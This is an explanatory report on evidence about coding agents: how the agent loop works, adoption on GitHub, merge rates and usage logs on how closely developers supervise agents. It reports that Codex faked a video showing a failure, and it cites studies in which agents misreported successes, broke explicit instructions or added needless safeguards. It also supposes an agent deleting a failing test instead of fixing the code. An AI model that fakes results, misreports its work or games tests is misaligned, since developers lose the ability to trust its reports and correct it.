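# Do AI agents work in practice? The evidence from coding agents

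## What a coding agent is and what the dispute is about

A coding agent is software that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out programming tasks. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs commands and responds to the results until the model's output signals that the task is done. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the agents inside GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Coding agents spread quickly through the software industry from 2025 onwards, and vendors now also market "AI agents" for customer support, sales and other office work.

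People disagree about whether these products work as advertised. Programming is a good test case because developers took up agents earlier than most other workers and their work leaves a detailed record of who changed what and when. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "agent".

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) describes avoiding the word for about two years because everyone who used it seemed to mean something different. Willison once collected 211 definitions on Twitter, which fell into 13 groups. By September 2025 enough engineers agreed on one meaning for Willison to adopt it: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM is short for large language model.) A tool that fixes a bug while a developer watches is an agent by this definition, but it falls short of what business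 people often mean, which is a replacement for a member of staff. Willison called that sort of agent science fiction, arguing that only a person can take responsibility for an action and learn from the mistake. Willison also recorded a looser definition from OpenAI's press material of October 2025: "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". Some vendors use the word to relabel ordinary software.

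### The agent loop

The engineers' definition has the advantage that anyone can check it against how a program works. A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a surrounding program, which engineers call a harness. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines a coding agent as the combination of a language model and a harness.

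*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's harness works. The program first assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of tools the model may call (such as a command line or a web search), the rules on permissions and the name of the current folder, then sends it to the model. The reply contains either a final message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no tool request, which can take hundreds of round trips for a single task.

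The growing prompt is also the agent's short-term memory, because the model receives the record of earlier steps each time. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task can fill it. When that happens, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a small bug fix through Claude Code's version of the loop. The developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should. In the first turn, the model requests the command that runs the tests, and the output shows three failures. In the second, it requests the contents of auth.ts and the matching test file. In the third, it requests an edit to auth.ts and then another test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth reply contains a message that the bug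 is fixed and no tool request, so the loop stops.

Unless the developer sets a limit, the loop normally stops only when the model produces that final message. A developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent; a cap of two turns would have stopped the example before the edit. Developers also decide how much the agent may do without asking. In one of Claude Code's modes, the agent explores and plans but leaves the source files alone. In another, it edits files freely but needs approval for most commands. When someone refuses a request, the refusal goes back to the model as the tool's result, and the model usually tries another route or reports that it could not proceed. None of these settings checks whether the work is correct. In the auth.ts example, the passing tests support the final message, but the loop would also have ended if the model had written that message without running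 them.

### Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents

AI tools for programmers came in three generations, and studies of one are weak evidence about the others. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compare all three in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*.

Autocomplete came first. On 21 June 2022 GitHub (2022), which hosts much of the world's shared code, released Copilot to individual developers for $10 a month. Copilot suggested the next piece of code as the developer typed, and the developer accepted, changed or ignored it. Copilot did not work in a loop. Chatbots followed from late 2022, and developers copied code between the chat window and their own files.

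Interactive agents arrived in early 2025. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code on 24 February, and Willison (2025) wrote the same day that it could read and modify files and run commands and tests. A developer using an interactive agent sees the steps as they happen, approves or rejects changes, and can interrupt.

A developer gives an autonomous agent a task and comes back to a finished change. GitHub introduced one of these agents inside Copilot on 19 May 2025. Once assigned a written task, it starts up on a rented machine in a data centre, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and submits a draft for review. OpenAI's Codex offers a similar service.

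The last two categories overlap in practice. As Demirer and colleagues point out, Codex and Claude Code can run in either mode, and the same developer may steer one task closely and leave the next to the agent. The fact that a company uses Claude Code therefore doesn't show how closely anyone supervises it.

### From a line of code to a release

Code goes through several steps before it reaches users, and different kinds of evidence measure different steps. Suppose the auth.ts bug belongs to a project with several developers. Someone first describes the problem in an *issue*, an entry in the project's task list. A developer or an agent works on a separate copy of the code, called a *branch*, and saves the fix as a *commit*, a reversible change with a description. The developer then opens a *pull request*, which proposes adding one or more commits to the main code. Other developers review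 it and may ask for changes. If they accept it, they *merge* it into the main code. Later, the project packages the fix with many others into a *release*, a numbered version that users can install.

The three generations of tools help with different steps in this chain. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. Interactive agents write and edit whole files under supervision and help somewhat with commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents produce commits and pull requests themselves. In all three cases, people still decide what to release.

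A large number at one stage can accompany a small number at the next. Agents sometimes write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has complained, and a line count would include the extra 900 as output. Reviewers may reject a pull request. A project may also merge a change but never release it, or release it without anyone using it.

### Four questions in one

"Are agents real?" can mean at least four things, and a person can consistently answer yes to some and no to others.

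One question is whether developers use agents for actual work, and how many do. Agents can be widely used and still need close supervision, so a separate question is how much they do unsupervised. A person can make nearly all the decisions in a project even when an agent writes nearly all the code. Ververs and colleagues analysed the writings of four prominent early adopters from 2025 and then surveyed practitioners in 2026. In 2025 the developers decided the purpose and architecture and were responsible for the result, while agents worked in supporting roles. By 2026 agents were involved in much more of the work, but this basic division still held.

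People also dispute how reliably agents succeed. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the software engineer Luu describes a convincing video Codex produced of a feature working before a certain commit and failing after it. Luu repeated the steps by hand and found that Codex had faked the failure by recording the video in an artificial browser environment it had set up. Luu still went on to use agents more and more heavily. Heavy use by a skilled engineer is thus poor evidence that an agent's reports are true, though it is decent evidence that the agent is worth having for someone who checks its work.

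The last question, which matters most to whoever is paying, is whether agents lead to more useful software. Adoption alone does not answer it. Ververs and colleagues cite an August 2026 McKinsey study in which a quarter of organisations reported that productivity had at least doubled, while 30% reported that it had fallen.

### The case that agents are oversold

Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, made this case in October 2025 in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. People in the industry were calling 2025 the year of agents, but Karpathy proposed "the decade of agents" instead. He said an agent should be something like an employee or an intern, and nobody was giving an employee's job to Claude or Codex "because they just don't work". In his view, they could not remember what someone told them from one task to the next, were poor at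 using a computer, and were not intelligent enough. He expected these problems to take about ten years to fix, an estimate he said was based on intuition from 15 years in the field.

He also complained about agents as programming tools. He had just spent a little over a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a small ChatGPT-like system from start to finish. He said agents handled routine code well because the internet is full of examples of it, but they kept making mistakes on nanochat because its code was unusual. For example, Karpathy had written his own routine for synchronizing eight processors during training, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard component. They also added needless safeguards and used outdated functions. He could clean up their code, but he said the result was "not net useful". Autocomplete remained his "sweet spot" because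 typing the first few letters in the right place gave the model more information about what he wanted than a paragraph of English did. He said of the industry's enthusiasm, "It's slop", and wondered aloud whether fundraising was behind it.

Karpathy voiced these doubts as someone who used agents every day and called them "extremely impressive". In nanochat he let them write part of a report generator, and used them to rewrite one component in Rust, a programming language he knew less well, where he had tests and an older version to check against. If he was right about the pattern, agents will do well in demonstrations, which tend to feature familiar kinds of program, and disappoint on the unfamiliar code that experts are paid to write. Sceptics could also cite a randomised trial of early-2025 tools in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI.

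### The case that agents changed the trade in late 2025

Three months later, in a post of 26 January 2026, Karpathy wrote that agents had done about 20% of his coding in November and about 80% in December, with the rest done by hand and with autocomplete. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he called this the biggest change to his way of working in roughly two decades of programming, and thought the models had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". A month later, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", subject to "a number of asterisks". His example, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was a video dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes from a description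 in plain English. He said it would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

Others date the change to about the same time. Ververs and colleagues connect it with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and so has an interest in the matter, said that "pretty much 100%" of his team's code now came from it. *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, by addyo, quotes this remark and adds that such shares may apply more to new or personal projects than to old code.

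A case from March 2026 partly addresses that reservation. Willison, in *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”*, describes how Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, set an agent to speed up Liquid, a page-building component that hundreds of people had been refining for 20 years. The agent ran around 120 experiments, and the resulting pull request made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmarks. The conditions were favourable because the goal was measurable and 974 existing tests could catch errors the agent introduced.

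The argument is that agents have become reliable enough to make delegating long tasks worthwhile, and that a modest improvement in the models can completely change a developer's habits if it takes reliability past that point. If so, measurements of early-2025 tools, including the slowdown trial, describe products that developers have since stopped using. A March 2026 blog post makes this argument in its title, *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened*.

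In his January post, Karpathy reversed himself on coding agents that run tools in a loop, but he did not describe agents that could work as employees. Willison had pointed out this difference the day after the October interview appeared, when he noted that Karpathy was using "agent" in the employee sense and replied that coding agents which run tools in a loop "are here already". Karpathy wrote in January that the models still made "subtle conceptual errors", built on wrong assumptions without checking them and failed to ask when something was unclear. He advised anyone with code that mattered to "watch them like a hawk". He also said that the main effect was less to speed him up than to let him do more, including projects that had not been worth the effort before. His January answers to the four questions were roughly yes on use, no on leaving agents alone, much better but still error-prone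 on reliability, and yes on producing more software, at least for him.

### The case that agents work but the gains are misreported

Demirer and colleagues accept that agents greatly increase the amount of code. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026, they estimate that developers who adopt all three generations of tools make 180% more commits, but that releases rise by only 30%. If they are right, enthusiasts who see much more code being written and customers who see little new software are both reporting accurately.

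Their explanation is that each stage needs human effort as well as output from the stage before. Suppose the amount of code grows by a factor *A* while the effort that goes into reviewing and integrating it stays fixed. In their model, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

(θ*A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the supply of code, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute. If θ is one half, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The gain shrinks again at the following stage. An agent that is better at writing code does little to prevent this shrinkage, but one whose work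 needed less review would do more.

An experiment that times people on a fixed list of tasks can also understate the value of agents, because it misses the projects that Karpathy says he would never have started without them. Those projects may account for much of the value. Demand for the extra software is harder to establish. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found a broad increase in new apps from mid-2025, but no rise in how much people used new apps during the apps' first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data do not show which, and they do not cover software that companies write for internal use.

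## Traces of agents in public code

Agents leave traces in the projects they work on, and anyone can look for them because GitHub publishes the full history of open-source projects. Researchers have used these traces to estimate how many projects use agents, how many commits agents write and how often projects accept agents' pull requests. The estimates don't rely on vendors' figures or developers' memories, but they depend heavily on which traces a researcher looks for.

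### How researchers detect an agent

If Claude Code commits its fix for the auth.ts bug, by default it adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the commit message, and the developer remains the author. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes several other traces. Configuration files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md contain instructions for agents working on the project. Some agents, including Devin and GitHub's autonomous Copilot agent, act through their own GitHub accounts. Others name their branches in a fixed way, so a branch whose name begins with "codex/" probably comes from Codex.

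Commits made with an agent don't always have a co-author line. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Codex normally doesn't add one, and that users of Claude Code and Cursor can remove theirs. The default for crediting Copilot in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, changed in three consecutive releases, so the number of co-author lines can change even when developers' work habits haven't. The lines can also overstate an agent's contribution. Many projects squash all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, and the combined commit may credit the agent even if a person wrote most of it.

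Searching only for an agent's own account can miss most of its commits. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories, each of which stores a project's code and its history. Combining several methods, they found 850,157 Claude Code commits up to October 2025. Searching by account alone found 28,154 of these, or 3.3%.

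Configuration files can overstate or understate agent use. A file shows that someone set up an agent, but they may have soon stopped using it. Other developers use agents every day but keep the files on their own machines. Branch name prefixes reveal Codex, which leaves few other traces, but users can change the prefix. This method also misses work that developers commit without a pull request.

Which agents a study detects depends on its method. Khosravani and Mockus calculate that searching only pull requests misses 79% of the Claude Code adopters identifiable from commits, while searching only commits misses essentially all Codex adopters.

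Researchers wouldn't need signatures if they could recognise an agent's work from its content. Horikawa and colleagues tested this by removing the signatures from commits and training software to tell agent commits from human ones. The best clue was verbosity. The typical Claude Code commit message had 73 words, and the typical human one had 10. But signed agent commits made up only 5.9% of the sample, and at that share two out of three commits that the best detector flagged had no agent signature. People have trouble too. Horikawa and colleagues describe a maintainer who closed a pull request of 8,770 added lines as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI had only supplied autocompletion, and there wasn't enough evidence to tell who was right.

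### Adoption in established projects

*Agentic Much?* gives the broadest estimate of adoption. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) first published it in January and later extended the data to 21 February. They combined all the methods above to look for 63 agents in 128,018 GitHub projects. Each project had at least 10 stars (bookmarks from users), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and had been active in the three months before they drew the sample in August 2025.

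An estimated 22.20% to 28.66% of these projects had adopted coding agents. The lower figure counts the 15,467 projects that had agent files, or instructions to keep such files out of the shared code, and another 12,951 that had only agent commits. The upper figure allows for hidden use. Only 61.03% of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. If agents are equally hard to see in projects without agent files, the true number of those projects using agents is about 21,220 rather than 12,951.

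That correction assumes that every project with an agent file and no agent commits was using an agent invisibly, but some had surely stopped. Robbes and colleagues looked at the 500 projects where the share of agent commits had fallen to zero from the highest levels. Half had added or edited agent files since the drop, which suggests that many were still using agents. False alarms are a smaller problem. Two of the researchers checked about 400 flagged commits and about 400 flagged pull requests by hand, and found that 2% of the commits and one of the pull requests had clearly been flagged by mistake.

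One file or one commit is enough for a project to count as having "adopted" an agent. Among projects with visible agent commits, the median project had agent help on 6.7% of its commits after adoption.

Young projects adopted agents most often, with agent files or references to them appearing in 26% of the youngest tenth of projects and 8% of the oldest tenth. Large projects adopted agents more often than small ones, which the researchers did not expect. Such files appeared in 16% of the largest tenth and 7% of the smallest, although large projects then used agents for a smaller share of their commits. Adoption also varied between organisations, from 26% of Microsoft's projects to 2% of those at HashiCorp, an infrastructure company. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, has a commercial reason to use agents in public.

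The median commit with agent help added 31 lines, compared with 11 for commits that appeared to be entirely human, and commits of more than 1,000 added lines were almost twice as common among agent-assisted commits. Robbes and colleagues classified 790 Claude Code commits by purpose and found that 36% were new features, 30% bug fixes and 7% routine chores. In an earlier study of human commits, the shares were 17%, 27% and 31%. But the two samples come from different projects, and young projects need more features and fewer chores regardless of who writes the code. Khosravani and Mockus, by contrast, found that Claude Code's commits looked more like maintenance. They concluded that the apparent mix of work depends on how people deploy an agent and how researchers detect it.

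### Adoption in new projects

In June 2026 the same team published *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of 12,794 projects created after the end of August 2025. Using data to early April 2026, they estimate that 71.83% to 76.15% of these projects had adopted agents. The same analysis, run on the older projects at about the same time, gave 26.46% to 32.89%.

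Agents also did more of the work in the new projects. Among those with agent files, 41.2% had agent help on more than a fifth of their commits, about twice the share among older projects. Robbes and colleagues write that a "large proportion" of the new projects were built almost entirely with agents, but they don't give a figure. The closest figure comes from their breakdown by programming language, where agents had helped with about three-quarters or more of the commits in roughly a quarter of cases.

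The researchers suspect that even this count is too low. In older projects, the median commit with no sign of an agent added 10 lines. In new projects it added 29, closer to the 42 lines of a commit with agent help. The researchers think it implausible that people suddenly began to write commits three times as long, and infer that many commits that looked human came from agents whose signatures someone had switched off. The inference is reasonable but unproven. Commits in new projects may be larger anyway because developers are building from scratch, and the comparison does not account for that.

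The sample also favours agents. A project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within a few months, which is easier with an agent. Many of the projects were tools for AI agents, and one individual created more new repositories with agent traces than Microsoft did. The 72% therefore applies to busy new public projects that attracted some attention, and is weak evidence about new software in general.

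### The share of commits that agents write

In February 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, mentioned that Claude Code wrote about 4% of GitHub commits. The figure appears to come from *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), a newsletter published on 5 February by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. There, the 4% referred only to public commits, a qualification that METR omitted. O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos also forecast that Claude Code would write more than 20% of daily commits by the end of 2026.

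AI Focus' blog post *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (1 April 2026) gives a slightly later figure and the counts behind it. In the week of 29 September 2025, Claude Code accounted for 180,000 of 27.7 million public commits, or about 0.7%. In the week of 16 March 2026, it accounted for 2.6 million of 57.8 million, or 4.5%, and all AI coding tools together accounted for about 5%. Claude Code's share grew very quickly over the six months, but little of that growth came after early February.

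Samples of more established software give similar shares. Horikawa and colleagues counted commits in 1,226 busy repositories created before April 2020 that had received at least one pull request from an agent. Between June 2025 and August 2026, five agents accounted for 6% of those commits, excluding Codex, which the method could not identify. In *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), the share of commits that declared AI assistance rose from 0.08% to 4.92% in the year to July 2026. The share from agents' own accounts was about 0.4% at both the start and end of that year. Nearly all the visible growth in these packages therefore came from developers who committed under their own names and credited an agent.

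All these shares are minimums for the code they cover, since they leave out unsigned agent work. They also count commits, and a commit can be one corrected typo or a thousand new lines.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

Pull requests also record whether projects accepted the work. Most studies of these decisions use AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596 pull requests that the agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars.

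*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of the agents' pull requests and closed 21.6% without merging; the rest were still open when data collection ended. The merge rate was 82.6% for Codex, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for Copilot. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) breaks the rates down by task: 84% for documentation, 79% for scripts that test and build code automatically, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) excludes pull requests that were still open and finds that projects merged 77% of those from agents and 83% of those from people.

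The data do not show that Codex was twice as good as Copilot or that agents were nearly as good as people.

Codex users tend to revise a change privately and open a pull request when they are satisfied, while Copilot opens a draft at the start and revises it in public. On a website that tracked merge rates in October 2025, Codex's rate was 86.6% and Copilot's was 63.2%. Excluding drafts raised Copilot's rate to 93.1%, as Robbes and colleagues note in their paper on detection. The agents also did different kinds of work. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that Copilot opened a quarter of the bug fixes in AIDev but only 11% of the new features.

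The person who accepts an agent's pull request is often the one who asked the agent for it. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the developer's own account, and that developer may have the right to merge them. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in AIDev were merged within six minutes, which leaves little time for review. In a set of performance fixes, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. Once approved, 95% of agents' pull requests and 96% of people's were merged. Merge rates partly hide the gap in approval because authors can merge unapproved work.

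Unreviewed merging may have become less common since AIDev's data ended. In the repositories that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) covers, the share of agent pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, about the same as the share for human pull requests.

The choice of projects also affects the merge rate. When *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) restricts AIDev to repositories with at least 500 stars, the merge rate among closed agent pull requests drops to 61%. The clearest evidence comes from *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026), which studied 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed infrastructure code, the files that set up servers, networks and access rights. The study separated pull requests that openly came from an agent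 from those where only the commits revealed the agent's involvement.

| Who made the pull request | Merge rate | Raw difference from people | Difference within the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no agent trace | 78.9% | – | – |
| Agent visible only in the commits | 87.4% | +8.5 points | −4.0 points |
| Agent named on the pull request | 76.3% | −2.6 points | −10.4 points |

The last column also adjusts for the size of the change, the software involved and the month. The agents in the second row have a much higher merge rate than people in the raw figures, but a slightly lower one within the same repository. This reversal happens because developers used these agents mostly in projects with high merge rates. People's own pull requests had a merge rate of 86.2% in those projects and 75.6% elsewhere.

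*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests from AIDev and found that the submitter's attributes mattered most to the outcome, for agents' work as well as people's. An earlier study by Watanabe and colleagues, which *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises, accounted for differences between developers by comparing Claude Code pull requests with human ones from the same developers in the same projects. Claude Code's were still merged less often. With projects or developers held constant, agents' work seems to do somewhat worse than people's, and the gap is wider when the agent's name is on the pull request. Barrak and colleagues found that Copilot's merge rate was 86.6% when a developer submitted its commits and 70.3% when Copilot opened the pull request. Developers may have checked the work before submitting it, or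 reviewers may be stricter with a bot.

A rejection is weak evidence that the code was bad. Barrak and colleagues read 60 rejected agent pull requests from the types of change where agents did worst. Twelve had been replaced by another pull request, 27 had no recorded reason, and only four closures were explicitly about an agent having done the work.

### Deployment, usefulness and steering

These traces show that developers use agents for actual work. By early 2026, agents were contributing to a large minority of established public projects and most of the busy new ones, and developers were merging most of what the agents submitted.

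Usefulness is harder to judge from the same records. A merge shows that someone with the right to accept a change did so, but the change may still need work. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests underwent further changes, including bug fixes. Agents matched people on one narrow measure of quality. Barrak and colleagues compared pairs of pull requests from the same repositories and found that 10.4% of those by agents and 10.3% of those by people introduced configurations likely to waste computing resources. Blind reviews by maintainers test quality more directly, and finding out whether projects produce more requires comparing their output before and after they adopt agents.

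The traces show even less about how much people steer the agent. A developer who dictates every step and rewrites half the result can leave the same co-author line as one who never reads the code. The instructions given to the agent are rarely public. Codex links its pull requests to a record of every prompt and command in the session, but Robbes and colleagues found that outsiders cannot open it.

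## Usage logs and observation of developers at work

Usage logs record what a tool's users and its agent did, including messages, commands, approvals and refusals. They help researchers see how closely developers steer the agent, which public code cannot show. The companies that sell agents hold the largest collections. Academic researchers watch developers at work or use smaller sets of logs that developers have chosen to publish.

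### How long an agent works between messages

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' programs use to reach its models. The Claude Code data covered whole sessions. The API data covered a wider range of uses, but the researchers could see only single tool calls (requests by the model to run a tool) and could not join them into sessions. For privacy reasons, the researchers did not read the transcripts but had Claude classify them and worked with the grouped results. Outsiders cannot check the classifications against the conversations, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the findings.

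The main measure is the length of a turn, which here means all the work between a user's message and the moment Claude Code stops. It may stop because it has finished, it has a question or the user interrupted it. The whole auth.ts fix would count as one turn.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell slightly, which Anthropic suggests was because the user base, which doubled between January and mid-February, had become more varied, and because people had returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

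In early 2026, people who used Claude Code interactively mostly exchanged short messages with it, and long unsupervised runs were rare. Long runs still made up a larger share of running time than of turns, because one 45-minute turn lasts as long as sixty 45-second turns. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model shortens turns and a harder task lengthens them.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check from outside the company. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that saves session logs alongside the code. The pattern in the Claude Code sessions is similar, with a median turn of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. These developers are early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own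 repository.

### More automatic approval, more interruption

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it proceed automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool about ten times.

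These two trends are compatible because approving and interrupting are different ways to catch the same mistake. Suppose Claude Code is about to delete a failing test instead of fixing the code. A new user who approves each action refuses the command before it runs, so there is nothing to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned on automatic approval sees the deletion in the output and has to stop the agent. Interruptions would therefore rise with automatic approval even if the agent made no more mistakes.

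Anthropic concludes that experienced users still monitor the agent. That is probably right on average, but the users who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. They are also unusually heavy users, since the figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

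The API data show a similar move away from step-by-step approval. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes inferred human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

In the same data, software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. This measure probably overstates programming's share of agent deployments, because a coding task often needs many calls to read, edit and test files.

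Anthropic also reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with Claude Code asking for clarification in about 3% of turns and users interrupting in about 4.5%. The disagreement may come partly from definitions, since Baumann and colleagues seem to count only questions the agent asks through a dedicated tool, which would leave out questions in an ordinary reply.

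### The claim that users hold agents back

Anthropic infers a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, but none of its three pieces of evidence is conclusive.

The longest turns grew steadily longer, without a jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic takes this to mean that existing models could already work more autonomously than users let them, and that users gave them more autonomy as they came to trust the tool. But improvements to the product and changes in who was using it could also produce steady growth. The fall after mid-January, which Anthropic attributes partly to new users, shows how strongly the mix of users can affect this measure.

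Anthropic's own staff provide more direct evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that people could safely intervene less by the end of the year, but it does not show that they had been intervening too much before. Anthropic released a better model in November, which would both raise the success rate and reduce the need for help.

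METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the two numbers are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a human would need, and an agent may finish the same task much faster, so some 42-minute turns could already contain work near the model's limit. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised on important work.

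Developers' reactions suggest that much of their supervision is useful. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. Some of this pushback supplied information that users had left out, so the agent was not necessarily wrong half the time.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what developers object to. They analysed 20,574 public sessions, more than a quarter of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained. In 38% of episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted. In 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by announcing a success that the developer then found to be false. Faulty code appeared in 18%.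 (An episode could belong to more than one category.)

In 90.5% of these episodes, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust, and the damage was hard to reverse in just 11. The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, although a growing share involved agents violating instructions or misreporting results.

Tang and colleagues credit developers' vigilance for the lack of damage. They point out that 91% of the episodes with a visible resolution needed the user to push back. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study counted an episode only if the developer had objected, so it would have missed any mistake an agent corrected before anyone complained. The figure also covers only the 9% of episodes that had a visible resolution.

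None of these studies compared similar tasks done with and without supervision, which a proper test of Anthropic's claim would require. The claim is most plausible for tasks with good automatic tests, which catch many mistakes without anyone watching. It is least plausible for tasks that depend on following a developer's particular instructions, since agents break those most often.

### Who decides what

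Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done. Execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. In the auth.ts example, deciding to fix the code and keep the tests would be planning, and choosing which lines to edit would be execution.

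On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions by Claude. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

These figures cover only interactive use. The study excludes "headless" use, in which Claude Code works from a single prompt without a conversation, often as part of an automated system. It also excludes sessions in other companies' code editors. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, and people presumably make fewer of the decisions in those sessions.

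*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) studied how developers control coding agents. The title refers to "vibe coding", Karpathy's term for accepting what the AI writes and forgetting that the code exists. Between August and October 2025, the researchers observed 13 developers with at least three years' professional experience for 45 minutes each, and analysed survey answers from another 99.

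None of the 13 developers vibe coded. Nine reviewed every change the agent made. Three who were working outside their usual field did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions closely and tested the resulting program. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and asked the agent to explain how the existing system worked. Two of the developers had plans of more than 70 steps but let the agent carry out no more than six at a time.

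The survey answers help explain this caution. Among respondents who mentioned small or simple tasks, 33 considered agents suitable and one did not. For complex tasks, 3 considered them suitable and 16 did not, and for fitting new code into existing or old systems, 3 did and 17 did not. Twelve respondents said agents could not replace human expertise or decisions, and nobody said they could. One of the observed developers, however, said agents had helped him move a project to a different software framework in three days, a job he would have expected to take two weeks.

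The researchers observed only 13 developers, who may have reviewed code more carefully because they were being watched. The survey went to people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and 6% replied. These respondents probably liked agents more than most developers do, which makes their reservations more persuasive. Both parts of the study predate the models of November 2025. Huang and colleagues expected developers to keep supervising agents as the tools improved, but thought they might no longer need to review every line.

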